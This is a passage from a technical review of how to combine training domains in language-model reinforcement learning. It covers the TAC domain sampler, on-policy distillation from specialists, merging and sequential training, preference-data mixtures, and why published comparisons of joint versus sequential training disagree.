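TAC calculates the learnability $\hat{L}$ from the average absolute advantage in the batch. With four answers per prompt and a right-or-wrong check, that average is 1 when two answers are right, 0.87 when one or three are right, and 0 when all or none are. TAC then converts the average to standard deviations above or below its recent mean. The transferability $T$ is the average cosine between the domain's recent gradient direction and those of the other domains, rescaled so that the lowest-scoring domain is near 0 and the highest near 1. The mixing coefficient $\beta$ is 0.2, so transferability gets four fifths of the weight.

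A running value $Q$ smooths these scores, with each new score counting for 30%. The probability of picking domain $m$, which the method has already picked $n_m$ times, is

$$P(m) \propto \exp\left(\frac{Q_m + 0.2/\sqrt{n_m+1}}{0.85}\right)$$

The term with $n_m$ gives rarely sampled domains a small bonus. A domain with $\hat{L}=1.5$ and $T=0.2$ scores 0.46, while one with $\hat{L}=0$ and $T=0.9$ scores 0.72. If these were the only two domains and their scores persisted, the second would get about 58% of the batches. With $\beta=1$, which ignores transfer, the first would get about 85%.

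The experiment covered maths, coding, logic, simulation (mostly predicting the inputs and outputs of programs), questions about tables, and science. All rewards came from automatic checks. The table shows average percentage accuracy across the six domains, from three seeds.

| Schedule | Qwen 1.7B | Llama 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.8 | 22.2 |
| Random domain for each batch | 31.8 | 29.2 |
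| Maths first, then the other domains | 32.0 | 29.7 |
| Learnability only ($\beta=1$) | 32.1 | 28.5 |
| TAC ($\beta=0.2$) | 33.9 | 31.3 |

TAC beat random sampling by 2.1 points on both models and added less than 1% to the running time. TAC still led by 1.9 points on the Qwen model when maths and science had three times as many prompts as simulation and tables.

A schedule that follows local progress can lose coverage, as the learnability-only sampler did. The learning signal for science rose sharply between steps 30 and 50, and by about step 60 science filled roughly half of the batches and remained the largest domain afterwards. TAC also increased science for a while, but then moved towards tables, whose gradients aligned better with those of the other domains. On the Llama model, sampling by learnability alone performed worse than random sampling.

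Such a sampler can also miss forgetting. A domain scores zero if the model always solves it or never solves it, so the sampler visits both kinds less often. If the model then gets worse at a domain it had solved, the sampler cannot detect the decline until its next visit. TAC limits this risk by going through all the domains five times at the start of each pass, but no term in its score measures a loss of skill. Giving every domain a minimum share of the samples would be a simple safeguard.

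The learnability term would need replacing for RLHF because GRPO rescales the reward model's scores. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, the average absolute advantage after rescaling is about 0.8, whether or not the policy has mastered the prompt.

### Five ways to combine three skills

Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, compared the main designs on one 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. Every method started from the same supervised checkpoint and had to combine maths, instruction following and software engineering. The reinforcement learning used automatic checks. Because the specialists improved by different amounts, the researchers normalised each domain's accuracy $s$:

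$$\tilde{s} = \frac{s - s_{\text{start}}}{s_{\text{specialist}} - s_{\text{start}}}$$

The domain scores below rescale the published accuracies so that zero matches the starting model and one matches a specialist trained on that domain alone.

| Method | Maths | Instructions | Software | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy distillation from three specialists | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.937 |
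| Joint training | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.882 |
| Merging by adding the specialists' weight changes | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.857 |
| Offline fine-tuning on the specialists' answers | 0.81 | 1.01 | 0.65 | 0.824 |
| Sequential training | 0.57 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.775 |
| Merging by averaging the weights | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.328 |

Averaging the weights of three specialists keeps only a third of each one's change, and it recovered about a third of the gain. The sequential run trained instruction following, then maths, then software engineering, and its maths score fell during the last stage. This is evidence that training in sequence risks forgetting, but it covers only one order.

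Distillation's lead over joint training is less certain than its lead over the sequence. The two maths tests together contain 60 problems. One more correct answer would raise the maths score by 0.18 and the overall average by 0.06, which is about the size of the gap between distillation and joint training.

In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer and the specialist for that domain grades every token of it. The advantage of token $y_t$ is

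$$\hat{A}_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the student, and each probability depends on the prompt and the answer so far. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.3 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the advantage is +0.69 and training makes the token more likely. If the student gives it 0.4 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the advantage is −2.08. GRPO gives one score to a whole answer, so a sound step in a failed solution gets the same penalty as the mistake. Training on the student's own answers is also on-policy, which seemed to limit forgetting in the experiments by Chen and colleagues.

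This detailed signal speeds up the final stage. The student reached its teacher's level on instruction following after about 25,000 samples and on software engineering after about 30,000, while joint training needed the full 150,000 to 180,000 per domain to come close. The student's figures exclude training the specialists, which took about 150,000 to 175,000 samples each. Distillation therefore takes more samples overall unless a developer already has the specialists. Its practical advantage is that teams can train the specialists in parallel and restart one without affecting the others.

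Distilling from a stronger teacher can make the student worse. Ma and colleagues replaced the maths specialist with a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model that was much better at maths. This model did not come from the student's own checkpoint, and its initial divergence from the student was about five times the specialist's. The student's score on AIME26 fell from 65.3% to 51.6%, below its level before distillation. In a variant that used the teacher's 64 most likely tokens at each position, maths scores fell below 1%.

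Using teachers larger than the student also changes the balance between learning and forgetting. In *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter student learned agent tasks from 8-billion-parameter teachers. Supervised fine-tuning on the teachers' answers recovered 99.3% of their ability but lowered scores outside the trained domains by 14.8 points. On-policy distillation recovered only 73.3% but lowered those scores by just 3.3 points. In *No Pain, More Gain*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) found that how well a student recovers its teachers' skills depends heavily on its starting weights, and that its initial benchmark scores do not reliably predict which starting weights will work.

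### Repairing a sequence with distillation

A developer who has already committed to a sequence can use the same signal to recover skills lost along the way. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Yang and colleagues did this midway through the pipeline by distilling from three earlier checkpoints: the supervised model for maths, a version of that model after RLHF for human preferences, and a recent checkpoint from the pipeline for the remaining skills.

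The model relearned maths from its own earlier version, so distillation acted as a direct remedy for forgetting. In a test on maths alone, distillation raised the AIME25 score from 89.9% to 92.0% within 30 steps, while GRPO reached 91.0% after 25, a difference of less than one problem. The results on chat are stronger. On the hard prompts of ArenaHard, 52 steps of distillation raised the score from 71.5% to 85.5%, while RLHF from the same start reached 80.7% after 160 steps. Again, the comparison does not count the training of the RLHF teacher.

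Distillation can itself cause forgetting in areas that no specialist covers. To address this, the training of Nemotron 3 Ultra, another NVIDIA model, uses an earlier checkpoint of the student as the teacher for those areas (*Branch and Consolidate*, 2026). In *Beyond Policy Discrepancy*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead weaken a domain's distillation signal as the student catches up with its teacher, and strengthen it again if automatic checks show the student getting worse.

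### Mixtures of preference data

Su and colleagues used preference data to compare joint training with training separate specialists, but they trained judge models rather than the models the judges would grade. Each judge reads two answers, writes a critique and picks one. It earns a reward when its choice matches the dataset's label. The training data contained 74,000 pairs about maths, code and safety.

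Joint training of a 7-billion-parameter model based on DeepSeek-R1 reached 78.7% on RM-Bench, a test of such judgements. The three specialists averaged 81.3% on their own domains, and distilling them into one judge also gave 81.3%. On RewardBench 2, a harder test, the joint judge scored 68.6% and the distilled one 74.7%. Adding code data to maths did little harm, but adding safety data to the joint run lowered maths accuracy by about three points, compared with about one point with distillation.

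Some of the interference came from the lengths of the critiques. Maths produced 63% of all the tokens, code 22% and safety 15%, so a loss averaged over tokens gave maths most of the influence. Rebalancing the domains during distillation raised code accuracy by 3.4 points and safety accuracy by 2.5, with almost no loss in maths. Giving the teachers written criteria for each domain added another 1.7 points overall. Since the joint run apparently had neither feature, part of distillation's lead may not come from separating the domains. When short and long tasks are mixed, checking each task's share of the tokens as well as its share of the prompts would reveal this kind of imbalance.

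Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024) made a case for mixing preference training with other training in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*. They proved that, for some datasets, DPO followed by supervised fine-tuning never approaches the best compromise between the two losses, however long each stage runs. Alternating between the two objectives does, with a gap that shrinks in proportion to $\log T/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ steps.

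Their simplest method, ALRIGHT, flips a weighted coin before every step to choose between a DPO update and a supervised one. MAXRIGHT instead picks the objective that is currently further from its own optimum, after weighting. They tested both on Llama-3-8B, using human comparisons for DPO and answers written by GPT-4 for imitation. With equal emphasis on the two objectives, the results were:

| Training | Win rate against the dataset's answers (%) | MMLU (%) |
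|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 65.6 | 72.8 |
| Both losses at every step | 84.2 | 73.4 |
| ALRIGHT | 85.8 | 72.7 |
| MAXRIGHT | 86.1 | 73.4 |

An AI judge decided the win rates. Computing both losses at every step increased the running time by up to 58%, while the alternating methods added little time. The theorem shows only that bad cases exist, and it applies when supervised training comes last, whereas most pipelines put it first. Still, the experiment suggests that a developer who has both datasets should not automatically give each its own stage.

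### Why the comparisons disagree

| Comparison | Feedback | How the order was chosen | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, four tasks | Automatic checks, with an AI judge for writing | From measured transfer | Sequence 5.2% better |
| Yang and colleagues, maths, science and logic | Automatic checks | Tried all six | Joint 71.9%, sequences 56.3% to 70.0% |
| Ma and colleagues, three tasks | Automatic checks | One fixed order | Joint 0.882, sequence 0.775 |
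| *Transferability for General Reasoning*, six domains | Automatic checks | By hand, maths first | Within half a point |
| Fernando and colleagues, two objectives | Human comparisons and written answers | One fixed order | Joint 84.2%, sequence 65.6% |

The choice of order explains much of the disagreement. The six orders of maths, science and logic averaged 63.9%. Joint training beat that average by eight points, but it beat the best order, which was selected using the same test scores, by only two. The only clear win for a sequence came from an order chosen by measuring transfer. For a developer who cannot measure transfer, joint training is a better choice than a guessed order.

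The best choice can also differ between pairs of tasks in the same model. When Yang and colleagues trained logic and science in sequence, in either order, the logic score fell below that of a logic specialist, and mixing the two tasks fixed the problem. For maths and science, training maths first beat mixing. With all three tasks, joint training gave the best logic score (95.4%, against 87.3% for the best sequence) but a lower maths score (80.4% against 84.0%).

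The number of tasks has no consistent effect in these studies. In a longer sequence, later stages have more chances to damage what the model learned earlier, but in a larger mixture, each task gets a smaller share of every batch. Joint training worked well with five checkable tasks in *To Mix or To Merge* and poorly with the four domains in *One Step, One Lead*.

The type of feedback may partly explain that last difference, since one of the four domains was open-ended chat. Maths prompts drop out of GRPO's updates once the model solves them, but chat prompts keep contributing even after the model has mastered them. Chat's share of the updates can therefore grow during a joint run even if its share of the prompts stays fixed. None of the studies isolates this effect. Mixing also cannot remove a real conflict between objectives. When Huang and colleagues trained helpfulness and harmlessness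 together, the result was almost the same as when they trained helpfulness last.

The way teams tune their runs tends to favour sequences in industry and mixtures in research. A separate stage can have its own learning rate, answer length, sampling temperature and stopping point, and the NVIDIA teams adjusted many of these. Research comparisons usually give every stage similar settings, which removes a main reason to separate them. A joint run has fewer settings to tune, but a setting that works for long maths solutions may work badly for short chat answers.

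Training on tasks in sequence is still the right choice when one stage makes the next easier to learn, as RLHF did for maths in the first Nemotron-Cascade. It is also the right choice when tasks take such different amounts of time that they cannot share a batch efficiently, or when a new task is added after the rest of training has finished. In that last case, if the old prompts are no longer available, the developer can still use the old checkpoint as a teacher.
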